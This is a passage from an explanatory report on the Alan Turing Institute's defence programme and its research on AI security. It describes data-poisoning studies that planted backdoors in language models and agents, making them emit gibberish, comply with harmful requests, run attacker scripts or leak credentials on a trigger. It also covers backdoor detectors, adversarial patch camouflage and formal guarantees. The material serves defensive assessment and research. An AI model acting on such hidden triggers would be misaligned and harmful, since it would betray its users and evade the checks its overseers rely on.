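# AI robustness and assurance research in the Alan Turing Institute's defence programme

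## The programme, its research groups and the problems they study

The Alan Turing Institute is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). It was founded in 2015 and is based at the British Library in London, and the government is its main funder. One branch works on defence and national security with partners across government. Its staff build tools for intelligence analysts, train software agents to defend computer networks, and analyse radio signals. They also study the risks of machine learning itself. They examine how a trained model fails when someone attacks it or when conditions change, and what evidence a military or security user should ask for before relying on it.

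In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute called this branch the Defence & Security programme or the Defence & Security Grand Challenge. *Research Associate, AI for Critical Infrastructure Cyber Security* (2025), a job advertisement published while the institute was reorganising around three such challenges, uses the name Defence and National Security Grand Challenge. The current name is "Defence and National Security", although the institute still used "Defence & Security programme" in an advertisement that closed in July 2026. Below, "the defence programme" refers to the branch under any of these names.

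### Research groups and people

The programme's centre for basic research on military AI began in July 2022 as a joint venture with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) lists the centre's first subjects, including learning from small amounts of data, war gaming, managing multiple sensors, ethics, and "understanding the limits of AI models", which is the closest to robustness. The ministry paid for the centre through its Chief Scientific Adviser, and Dstl expected five to eight new academic posts at the start.

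Its name has varied. Dstl announced it as the AI Research Centre for Defence (ARC-D) and said it had first been called the Defence Centre for AI Research (DARC). ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research* calls it DCAR. The Turing later renamed it Defence AI Research (DARe), a name still in use in November 2025, when the University of Warwick's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts* quoted Richard Walters as its lead research data scientist. Walters leads a project on helping analysts decide which data to look at first. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds the project, so the programme's public money does not come only from the defence budget. Warwick gives the grant as £1 million, while the government's notice, *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*, gives it as £1.25 million over two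 years.

DARe took an early interest in the vulnerabilities of machine learning models. In an undated Alan Turing Institute *Call for proposals*, the programme invited academics and companies to help write a report on these vulnerabilities in defence, so that it could choose its research priorities and start a toolbox of defensive techniques. The Institute lists Kureha Yamaguchi as a DARe researcher who works on adversarial attacks and the vulnerabilities of AI systems.

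Researchers at a second centre, AI for Cyber Defence (AICD), train agents to protect computer networks, mostly with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The centre's stated goal, in the Alan Turing Institute's *Research Associate, Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, is "autonomous and resilient cyber defence". Chris Hicks co-leads the centre, according to the institute. By August 2023, Vasilios Mavroudis had advertised three posts there and invited bids for research funding in *Research positions and project funding call (AI for Cyberdefence, Alan Turing Institute)* (Mavroudis, 2023). Agents that defend a network can themselves be attacked, so the group also studies attacks on learning systems, and both men worked on a 2025 study of how many poisoned documents it takes to corrupt a language model.

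The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) does policy research on what buyers of AI systems should do about the problems inside models that DARe and AICD mostly study. Rosamund Powell, a CETaS researcher, and Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University who has also held a research post at the Turing, wrote its framework for judging AI systems that security agencies buy from outside suppliers.

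Other teams publish less. An AI security team works with government partners on real-world problems. It wants skills in adversarial methods, the theory of deep learning, cryptography and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a neural network), according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Data Scientist, Defence and National Security* (2026). An engineering group, Turing Integrated Research Engineering, turns research into working tools for national security partners. The Institute was advertising jobs with the group in Cheltenham in September 2026. Applicants to either team must be eligible for Developed Vetting, a demanding level of British security clearance.

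The Turing is also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government launched in November 2024. Plexal, a company in the partnership, lists the other members as Oxford University, Queen's University Belfast, two government departments and the intelligence agencies. LASR aims to reduce "risks to and from AI" and to bring security research to market faster.

Because so many bodies overlap, a Turing affiliation on a paper is weak evidence of who commissioned it. In this report, work counts as the programme's if its authors belong to one of the programme's groups, its funding statement names the programme, or the Turing attributes it to the programme. A paper from LASR's Oxford partners would not qualify without one of those links, even if it dealt with the same attack as one of the programme's papers.

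### The turn towards defence

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, asking it to put defence and security first. Computer Weekly reported that Kyle wanted a coherent programme of work to serve the government's defence, national security and "sovereign ambitions" (sovereign here means capability under British control). Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding. According to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed on 15 August to "step up" defence work while keeping environment and health research where it served the government's missions or other funders' interests. Innes stepped down in September.

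The institute announced a new programme in October. Horton (2025) reported in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* that it had by then closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. The defence part of the plan included a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattack, and further research on AI security. National Technology News, in *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks*, described DARe, AICD and CETaS as existing work and reported that the institute had asked Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, to advise its board on how to support the government's defence ambitions.

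The institute came under more pressure in 2026. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that distributes most public research money, addressed its future in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The reviewers wanted the institute to have a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core" and to bring back external scientific advice. Press coverage in April, such as UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026), led with the criticism, which concerned strategic alignment and value for money. But the reviewers also found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", so their verdict gives no particular reason to distrust the research papers.

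George Williamson, who previously ran the government unit that builds devices for the intelligence agencies, became chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute in 2026. In October he said that "national resilience" would be the institute's main focus, and argued that Britain should not depend solely on systems it "can't inspect or control" (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). By 30 November a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*).

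The defence programme's leadership is at least partly shared. London Tech Week's *Tom Jeffery* lists Jeffery as Co-Director, Defence and National Security, and describes an earlier government career in foreign policy and national security. Tim Watson, a Loughborough University professor, became programme director in January 2022, and Computer Weekly later reported that Watson would lead the grand challenge. It is less clear whether Watson still shares the role.

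The groups are also changing. In April 2026 the programme set up a centre called AI for Data-Driven Advantage (AIDA), which does research and gives advice on "responsible, resilient and effective AI for Defence" (Alan Turing Institute, 2026). This description comes from an advertisement for a policy researcher that does not mention DARe, so it is unclear whether AIDA replaces the older centre or operates alongside it. In August the Alan Turing Institute described a new programme that builds on AICD. Its researchers will use agents based on large language models to protect old industrial control systems that operators cannot patch without disrupting service or voiding a safety certificate. This looks like a shift towards using AI to secure other systems. But the job also involves recording "known failure modes explicitly", and giving agents access to a power station's controls would make the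 older questions about attacks on AI more pressing.

### The basic concepts, in one example

Suppose an analyst uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to find vehicles in aerial images. Each image *x* is a grid of numbers. The classifier is a function *f* that returns either "vehicle" or "no vehicle". It has millions of adjustable parameters, usually written *θ*, which its developers set by training it on thousands of labelled images.

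*Robustness* is how well the classifier keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change. If it finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in summer pictures from one camera but only 60 in snow, it is not robust to snow. This failure involves no attacker, whereas LASR's definition of AI security covers harm that an adversary causes, so security and robustness overlap but are not the same subject.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a trained model get it wrong. In the standard example, the attacker adds a change *δ*, smaller than a limit *ε*, to an image *x* of a lorry. The model's output *f*(*x* + *δ*) is then "no vehicle", although a person would still see a lorry. An attacker without access to the image file can get the same effect by painting a pattern on the lorry's roof, though the pattern has to work from many angles and in different light.

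*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker plants harmful examples among the training images, perhaps by adding mislabelled pictures to a public collection that the developers download. This may simply make the classifier worse, or it may create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. A classifier with a backdoor could detect every ordinary lorry but miss any lorry with an orange square on its roof. A normal accuracy test would not reveal this, because the test images contain no orange squares. An attacker who can edit the model's parameters directly can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the data.

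*Uncertainty quantification* covers methods that estimate how uncertain a model's output is. If the classifier gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.9 on a large set of images, about nine in ten of them should contain a vehicle. The analyst can then check the uncertain cases by hand. However, the estimates may stop matching the real error rate in snow or under attack, when the analyst particularly needs them.

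*Verification* means showing, by proof or systematic checking, that a system meets a stated specification. For the classifier, a specification might require that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* no larger than *ε*. Proving this would rule out all such attacks on that image, which no number of failed attacks could do. The proof would not cover an orange square if painting one changes the image by more than *ε*, and it would not show that the classifier's original answer was right.

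*Assurance* is the wider job of gathering, judging and communicating evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. That evidence might include accuracy tests in snow, records of where the training images came from, the results of attempted attacks and any proofs. The standard of evidence depends on the use, and what is good enough for counting parked lorries in a traffic survey would be far too weak for choosing what to strike.

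### The 2024 call for research

The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge*, a 16-page call for proposals on AI security, is the fullest public account of what the programme wanted to know about these problems. Proposals were due by 2 September 2024. The call offered researchers at British universities and research institutes £50,000 to £200,000 per project for three to six months of work, ending by 31 March 2025. It was part of a longer programme that the Turing was running with government agencies, and each winning team was to meet a technical partner from that programme.

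The call has five areas. *Model security* concerns how a network's design affects its exposure to attack, whether its behaviour alone can reveal that someone has tampered with its parameters, and which properties can be guaranteed mathematically. *Data security* covers the protection of training data and the detection of synthetic images, sound or text. *Learning security* deals with the training process, including whether an attacker can rebuild private training examples from a finished model's parameters.

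The fourth area, *AI and cyber security*, is the most practical. Developers often shrink a model to run on a phone or a sensor, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer digits. The call described the evidence on whether this makes a model easier to attack as mixed, so the vehicle classifier might need testing in the laboratory and again after it is compressed to run on a drone. The same area includes tracing a model's "family tree" when a buyer cannot check its supply chain. It also covers the costs of defences, on which the call described academic reporting as "ad hoc and patchy at best". The fifth area, *evaluations and safeguards*, covers the most capable general models, including how far test results still hold after someone modifies the model.

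The programme wanted a theorist to lead each project because it considered analytical solutions more strategically valuable than experimental results. It also encouraged teams to report dead ends, which tend to go unpublished in academia. Both preferences make sense for a sponsor with long-term aims. A theorem can cover models that nobody has built yet, whereas an experiment shows only that one attack failed on one model, and a recorded dead end can keep other teams from repeating the work. But half a year was a short time to make progress on some of the questions, such as how to make computation on encrypted data practical for very large networks, which remained unsolved after years of work. The preference for theory is also somewhat at odds with the programme's other stated aim of producing deployable solutions within a few years.

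The work was unclassified, and researchers needed no formal clearance. They did need the programme's approval before publishing, which it promised not to withhold unreasonably. This requirement does not make a published proof or experiment any less sound, and readers can still check either. But it does make it harder to draw conclusions from the absence of a paper. If no paper from the call answers a question, perhaps nobody took the question up, or a team tried and failed, or the programme preferred to keep the answer private. Failed attempts may also be missing from the public record, since the call required a final report to the programme but did not promise that it would be published.

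## Checking whether a model was tampered with in training

One question in the 2024 call was whether a model's behaviour alone can show that someone has tampered with it. Most buyers need an answer because a supplier trained their model, often on public web material that nobody has read in full. Like the classifier with the orange-square trigger, a language model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models with and without a backdoor and tested both on the same benchmarks. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

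Researchers in the defence programme helped to measure how little poisoned training data an attacker needs to corrupt a language model. They also built a detector that looks for backdoor triggers while an agent is running.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an implausibly large amount, so large models looked safer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. The UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), the AI company Anthropic and the Turing ran the study jointly.

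The team pretrained 72 language models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. For the two smaller sizes, it also tried half and double the usual amount of text. It trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

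The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured its effect by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and recording how much the output's perplexity rose (perplexity is higher when text is less predictable). Text was already visibly degraded at a rise of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise passed 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size when only 100 were used.

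The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion, a share about 22 times as large. Yet the smallest model showed the weakest effect. Its perplexity rose by about 240 by the end of training, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest, according to charts Anthropic published.

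A percentage limit on contamination is therefore misleading. If a buyer insists that no more than 0.001% of the training text come from doubtful sources, the smallest model could still be trained on about 71 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed. The largest could be trained on about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needed. The same limit protects only the small model, and it gets weaker as training sets grow.

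The percentage of training data that is poisoned is still useful for judging damage to a model's general performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned share *ε*. The relative increase roughly followed *Cε*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* and *a* depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do and did not test for backdoors. A low percentage may therefore reassure a buyer about a model's general quality, but not about hidden behaviour.

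Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also tested fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task, using a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The finding matters to any organisation that adapts a bought model with examples written by outside contractors, because an attacker could infiltrate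 those contractors.

After at least 1,700 more training steps on clean text, the language-switching backdoor worked less often, but how fast it declined depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. The team had only three cases to compare, so it did not try to state a general rule. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a given amount of clean training will remove a backdoor.

The study covered only simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching language, and the team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that a commercial model normally receives. The largest model was also much smaller than the leading systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal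 data.

### The Turing's part in the study

Six of the thirteen authors were at the Turing. Ed Chapman, one of four core contributors, worked with Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute on the experiments that led to the main hypothesis. Chris Hicks was a senior adviser. Vasilios Mavroudis, Burak Hasircioglu, Ezzeldin Shereen and Carlos Mougan helped design experiments and analyse results, and ran some of the experiments in the appendices. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues.

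Anthropic credits its own Alignment Science team and the AI Security Institute's Safeguards team, but names no group within the Turing. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* does not name one either. The study is linked to the defence programme through two of its authors, Mavroudis and Hicks, whom the Turing introduced as the leaders of AICD in its podcast episode *To what extent can a computer network be actively managed and defended*. Their involvement is enough to count the study as partly the programme's work, though it does not show that AICD employed all six authors.

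### Later evidence on language models

Mavroudis and Hicks wrote that an attacker could fairly easily create "say, 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles", as The Independent reported. Getting such articles into a training set is harder than writing them, and Anthropic considers this the attacker's main constraint. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found a route that does not depend on Wikipedia, through public discussion pages where outsiders can add text to someone else's website. They also developed a way to estimate how much of this text survives web crawling and the filters that developers apply afterwards. Without such an estimate, it is hard to tell from a count of poisoned documents on the web how many reach the model.

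Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives clean later training that turns a model into an agent able to type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a script under the attacker's control. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in unrelated material, the largest model's figure fell to 10.5%.

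Backdoors can survive realistic training, at least in small models, but 250 documents may not be enough for a complex backdoor. The lowest dose Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 short documents, and at that dose the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study. The 1.4% figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues also cite Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive safety training, but Souly and colleagues expressly said they had not assessed this.

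Another result suggests that the effect of poisoning depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Each prompt contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists without the name, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Their explanation is that the model cannot separate the trigger from the task using poisoned examples alone, but can when it is also trained on clean examples of the same task.

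This means that clean data can make a backdoor stronger as well as weaker. An inspector who trains a test model on the suspicious examples alone could wrongly conclude that they are harmless. The finding does not contradict the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues, who included one clean refusal for every poisoned example and so always provided some contrast.

### Spotting a trigger while an agent runs

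AICD had already studied backdoors in agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) considers a user who got a trained agent from someone else. The user can inspect the agent's network and run it in a clean copy of its environment, but lacks the resources to retrain it and does not know what the trigger looks like. Dstl funded the research under a project on autonomous cyber defence, although the experiments used simple games.

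The researchers first tried a defence published by Bharti and colleagues in 2022, which cleans the agent's inputs. The defender collects observations from clean runs and works out the main directions in which they vary. The defence then splits each new observation *s* into *u* + *v*, where *u* lies along those directions and *v* is the remainder. It deletes *v* and passes *u* to the agent.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The defence worked against an obvious trigger, a white square in the corner of the screen, because nothing in clean play resembles the square, so it ends up in *v*. Vyas and colleagues instead used a missing brick as the trigger. Gaps in the wall are normal in Breakout, so this one stayed in *u* and reached the agent, even though the rules of the game made a gap in that position practically impossible. Collecting more clean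 samples or keeping a different number of directions made little difference. The cleaning also took several days, longer than training the agent.

The researchers then looked inside the network, using a different game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding lava. The backdoored agent walks into the lava when certain lava squares form a cross. Without this trigger, the backdoored agent and a clean one both scored about 95% over 1,000 runs of the game, so here too an ordinary test could not distinguish them.

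To build the detector, the researchers ran the agent through 10,000 clean episodes and recorded the activity of 64 neurons. From these records they set a normal range, leaving out the lowest 2% and highest 2% of values. In a new episode, the detector counts how many activations fall outside the range and raises an alarm if there are too many. It needs no example of a trigger, but it relies on the trigger causing unusual activity in the network even when the scene looks natural.

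At its best setting, the detector caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of those without one. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of 720 settings (nine ranges with 80 alarm limits each) using episodes already labelled as triggered, which a real defender would not have. A defender could use clean runs to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms but would have to guess how many triggers the detector would miss. The test also covered only one backdoored agent and one type of trigger.

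### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 contains a trigger. Over 1,000 episodes, the detector would catch that one with a probability of 0.92. It would also raise false alarms in 3% of the other 999, or about 30. The user would hear about 31 alarms, of which only about 1 would be real:

0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 29.97) ≈ 0.03

The detector looks much better in the paper because these rates give a headline F1 score of 0.94 when half of all episodes contain a trigger. If only 1 in 1,000 episodes contained one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09% for even half the alarms to be real. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it cuts the chance of a trigger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

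Whether 31 alarms are tolerable depends on the response to each one. Vyas and colleagues suggest a fallback such as handing control to a human. This might be acceptable for a slow-moving vehicle, but an operator who has dealt with 30 false alarms may not take the next one seriously. The attacker also chooses when to use the trigger, so a long period without attacks doesn't mean they will stay rare.

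In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) objected that the 2024 method detects backdoors but does not stop them. Their system monitors the probabilities an agent assigns to its possible actions, and substitutes a typical safe action when those probabilities stay abnormal for several steps. They found that backdoored agents show small shifts in these probabilities even without a trigger, which could help a buyer reject an agent before using it. They also extended the method to teams and competing agents. But they set the detection threshold so that about 5% of clean runs exceed it, and each of those would be a false alarm if the user treated every run as a separate case.

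### Checks open to a buyer

The options depend on what the supplier hands over. A buyer who can only query the model can test it with many prompts, usually with the help of a second, trusted language model. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), some compromised models even output that they have been modified when the auditor prompts them in the right way. But the auditor may never use the trigger. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger was a system date in 2026, which caused an agent to send out login credentials. Tests with the clock set to 2025 would have missed this, and an input filter would not normally remove a date.

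*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests an audit that analyses the text a suspect model generates. Even when the auditors knew which task the attacker had targeted, the audit detected only 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models in each of three runs. When the audit also had to identify the task, it did so correctly for 53 to 56 of the 108, including only 11 or 12 of the 36 models with the smallest dose of poisoned training data. It also flagged the same 1 of 30 clean models in every run, so repeating the audit would not have cleared that model.

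A buyer with access to the weights can scan a model for traces of its training. Bullwinkel and colleagues' Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner generates text from the suspect model and looks for memorised poisoned training data. It assumes a fixed trigger phrase, so it may miss triggers that vary in wording or position. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of this approach on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only 1 of 512 generated samples was related to the franchise.

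Other scanners examine the weights directly, but an unusual training method can look like tampering. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) at first flagged two of six clean models because their training used a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). After a correction, the detector cleared both and still caught every backdoored model in that test. But for one family of models, its threshold is based on a single clean example. A buyer should ask which training methods a scanner's false-alarm rate covers, and whether the model's supplier used one of them.

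If the supplier discloses the training data, the buyer can search it for poisoned documents. But a filter would need to be almost perfect to find a few hundred of them among billions of tokens, and the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment contained no German for a filter to find. Retraining the model from scratch on trusted data avoids that problem, but it is expensive and still depends on software that hasn't been tampered with. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes backdoors in the tools used to train an agent, such as the store of its past experience. Each new agent trained with a compromised tool inherits the backdoor, even if the buyer changes the network's design.

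Besides checking a model before purchase, a buyer can limit what it can do in use. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolation with few permissions, and requiring human approval for risky commands. These controls don't require knowing the trigger, and a rule against running downloaded scripts would block the attack they studied. The controls offer much less protection when the harm is an omission. If a backdoored classifier leaves a lorry out of its report, there is no command to block, and the analyst sees only an image marked "no vehicle".

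## Testing hostile and unfamiliar inputs, and measuring doubt

A model that nobody has tampered with can also miss a lorry. Someone may have altered the lorry to avoid detection, or the scene may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Ordinary accuracy tests don't cover either case.

### How practical are attacks on military AI?

Patrick Hinton (2023) assessed the threat for CETaS in *Adversarial AI*. Hinton, a British Army officer, had just finished a fellowship at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. The paper opens with a scenario in which software searches aerial photographs for an intelligence analyst and misses a squadron of enemy fighters on a rural airfield because the enemy has stuck coloured patches on them. The aircraft continue to attack friendly troops.

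Hinton argued that hostile inputs should be taken seriously because developers were concentrating on getting their systems to work and neglecting security, and because the field had no agreed standards for robustness. Researchers had made a Tesla misread a speed limit by putting a small sticker on the sign. Hinton also cited research that found no defence that could withstand specialised attacks.

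But most studies of adversarial camouflage had pasted patches onto still images. A real patch has to keep working as an aircraft flies over and the viewing angle changes. Designing one for each target is expensive, and Hinton thought that well-designed models and preprocessing, such as rescaling images, could stop most attacks. He also judged that attacks suit static objects better than moving ones, and that there was still time to deal with the risk. The parked fighters in the opening scenario are static and valuable, so these doubts apply less to them.

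Hinton's two most striking figures appear to come from *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues from the American think tank RAND. The figures are that a model would still identify a camouflaged moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds, and that a truly deceptive patch would have to be the size of a football field. Neither was measured. Zhang and colleagues calculated the first by assuming that the attack works on 99% of video frames, that the camera records 30 frames a second, and that errors in different frames are independent. The model then identifies the vehicle in 0.3 frames a second, or once every 3.3 seconds on average. But neighbouring frames look alike, so errors probably cluster. In 100 seconds of video, the same 1% would give 30 detections, but they could all fall within one second, which would be much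 less useful for tracking.

The football field estimate is extrapolated from a field test. Zhang and colleagues put printed patches on a Jeep, drove it around a remote property and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the three detection models. When they added patches digitally to existing images, detection fell almost to zero. Outdoors, the patches could stop a model from outlining the Jeep correctly, but only up to about 100 feet. Above that, the camera could not pick out the pattern clearly. Fooling a surveillance aircraft many miles away would require a vastly larger patch, while fooling a low-flying drone might not.

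Hinton also recommended denying adversaries information about a system. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps, using a standard set of small everyday pictures and an attacker who could alter every pixel. Secrecy made the attacker do more work but did not keep the model accurate enough to be useful. The model was right 73% of the time on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had an exact copy, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data and had to build a substitute.

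Other studies of overhead images also differ on how serious the threat is. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) describes patches as a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage, because a patch covering a small part of an object can hide all of it from a detector. However, in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) found that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide, so an attacker might hide an aircraft but still reveal that something was there.

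Research since Hinton's analysis has narrowed the threat but not removed it. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that the more practical a vehicle's camouflage was, the less well it fooled the detectors. But in *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a cheap and easy attack that uses a single printed patch on the roof of a car viewed by a fixed camera above a street. Their defence blacks out the background of training images and puts random patches on the cars, so the model learns to recognise a partly covered car. It raised the model's confidence under attack by up to 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the best existing defences. The method needs fewer than 1,000 labelled images, which makes it useful to a military user with few pictures of an enemy's vehicles.

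Hinton's scepticism is therefore most justified for a moving vehicle seen from far away, and much less so for a parked target or a camera at close range.

### Checking one sensor against another

A printed patch does nothing to a radar image, so Zhang and colleagues recommended combining sensors. They also simulated an attack on radar by adding foot-wide metal reflectors to the centre of vehicles in radar images. The detector's score for finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after they retrained the detector on images with reflectors. A defender can therefore counter a known attack quickly, but must first notice it, and a successful attack of this kind leaves no sign in the detector's output.

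*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) reports tests of sensor fusion for autonomous boats. Kimberly Tam has posts at the Turing and Plymouth University, but the Lloyd's Register Foundation places related work under the Turing's Sustainability mission, so the study does not count as the defence programme's. The system compares camera images with radar and the identity signals that ships broadcast. When an adversarial patch made the camera model detect objects that were not there, the unprotected model's average squared error was 0.25. Training the model on such patches reduced the error only to 0.20. The combined system's error was zero, probably because the other sensors showed nothing in the same place.

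Some other attacks were more successful. The combined system's error was again zero with one fake radar or identity signal, but it was 0.51 with three, compared with 0.64 for the unprotected system. When the attacker made small changes across several inputs, fusion cut the error from 0.50 to 0.32, while compressing the images instead cut it to 0.20. Walter and colleagues object that compression can also erase distant boats.

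The patches and fake signals in these tests added objects, but an attacker might instead want to hide a ship. A rule that rejects anything only one sensor detects might then reject the real ship. A rule that accepts a detection from any one sensor would find the ship but would also accept every fake. Majority voting does not solve this problem either. Zhang and colleagues point out that two of the three sensor systems on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 failed to identify her correctly.

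### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Tests like these show only how well a system withstands the attacks that testers tried. In its 2024 call, the Alan Turing Institute asked whether a *Lipschitz bound*, a limit on how fast a model's outputs can change as its input changes, could support a wider claim about security.

Suppose the vehicle classifier gives "vehicle" a score of 5 and "no vehicle" a score of 3. The gap, *g*(*x*), is 2. If a proof shows that the gap can shrink by at most 4 for each unit of change in the image, then for any change *δ* of size ‖*δ*‖:

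*g*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ 2 − 4‖*δ*‖

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as ‖*δ*‖ is less than 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. With more than two categories, the same limit must apply to the gap between the top score and each of the others.

How much protection this gives depends on how changes are measured. Suppose a black-and-white image has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If an attacker alters all 10,000 pixels equally, the certified limit of 0.5 covers changes of less than 0.005 per pixel, or about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each one by 0.5 has a size of 10, twenty times the limit. The certificate therefore protects against faint interference with the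 image file, but not against a physical change such as a painted roof.

For a large network, even the limit of 0.5 would be hard to prove. The simplest method finds the most that each layer can stretch a change and multiplies these figures together. This assumes that every layer can stretch the same change by its maximum, which may be impossible. For example, one layer might double changes in one direction and halve them in another, and the next layer might do the reverse. Together they would leave every change the same size, but the method gives a bound of 2 × 2 = 4. Ten such pairs would give a bound of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, when the true figure is 1. With a gap of 2, the certified distance would be about 0.000002 instead of 2. A bound of this kind also has to hold for every possible input, including images far stranger than the one in question.

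Formal verification tools can get closer to the true limit by examining the area around one image. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Once a tool fixes which units are on or off, the network becomes a linear function that the tool can check exactly. But 30 undecided units allow more than a billion combinations, and a large network has far more units. Some tools replace each unit with a simpler, conservative approximation. This is faster, but the approximation errors build up from layer to layer. The tool can then fail to prove that a safe answer is safe, so a failed proof is not evidence that an attack exists.

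Another method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from how often the answers agree. Wang and colleagues consider it impractical for aerial detection because it needs thousands of runs per frame. They note that certified defences for object detectors are rare, and that one of the few, ObjectSeeker, fails against large or multiple patches.

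### Compressed models and manipulated inputs

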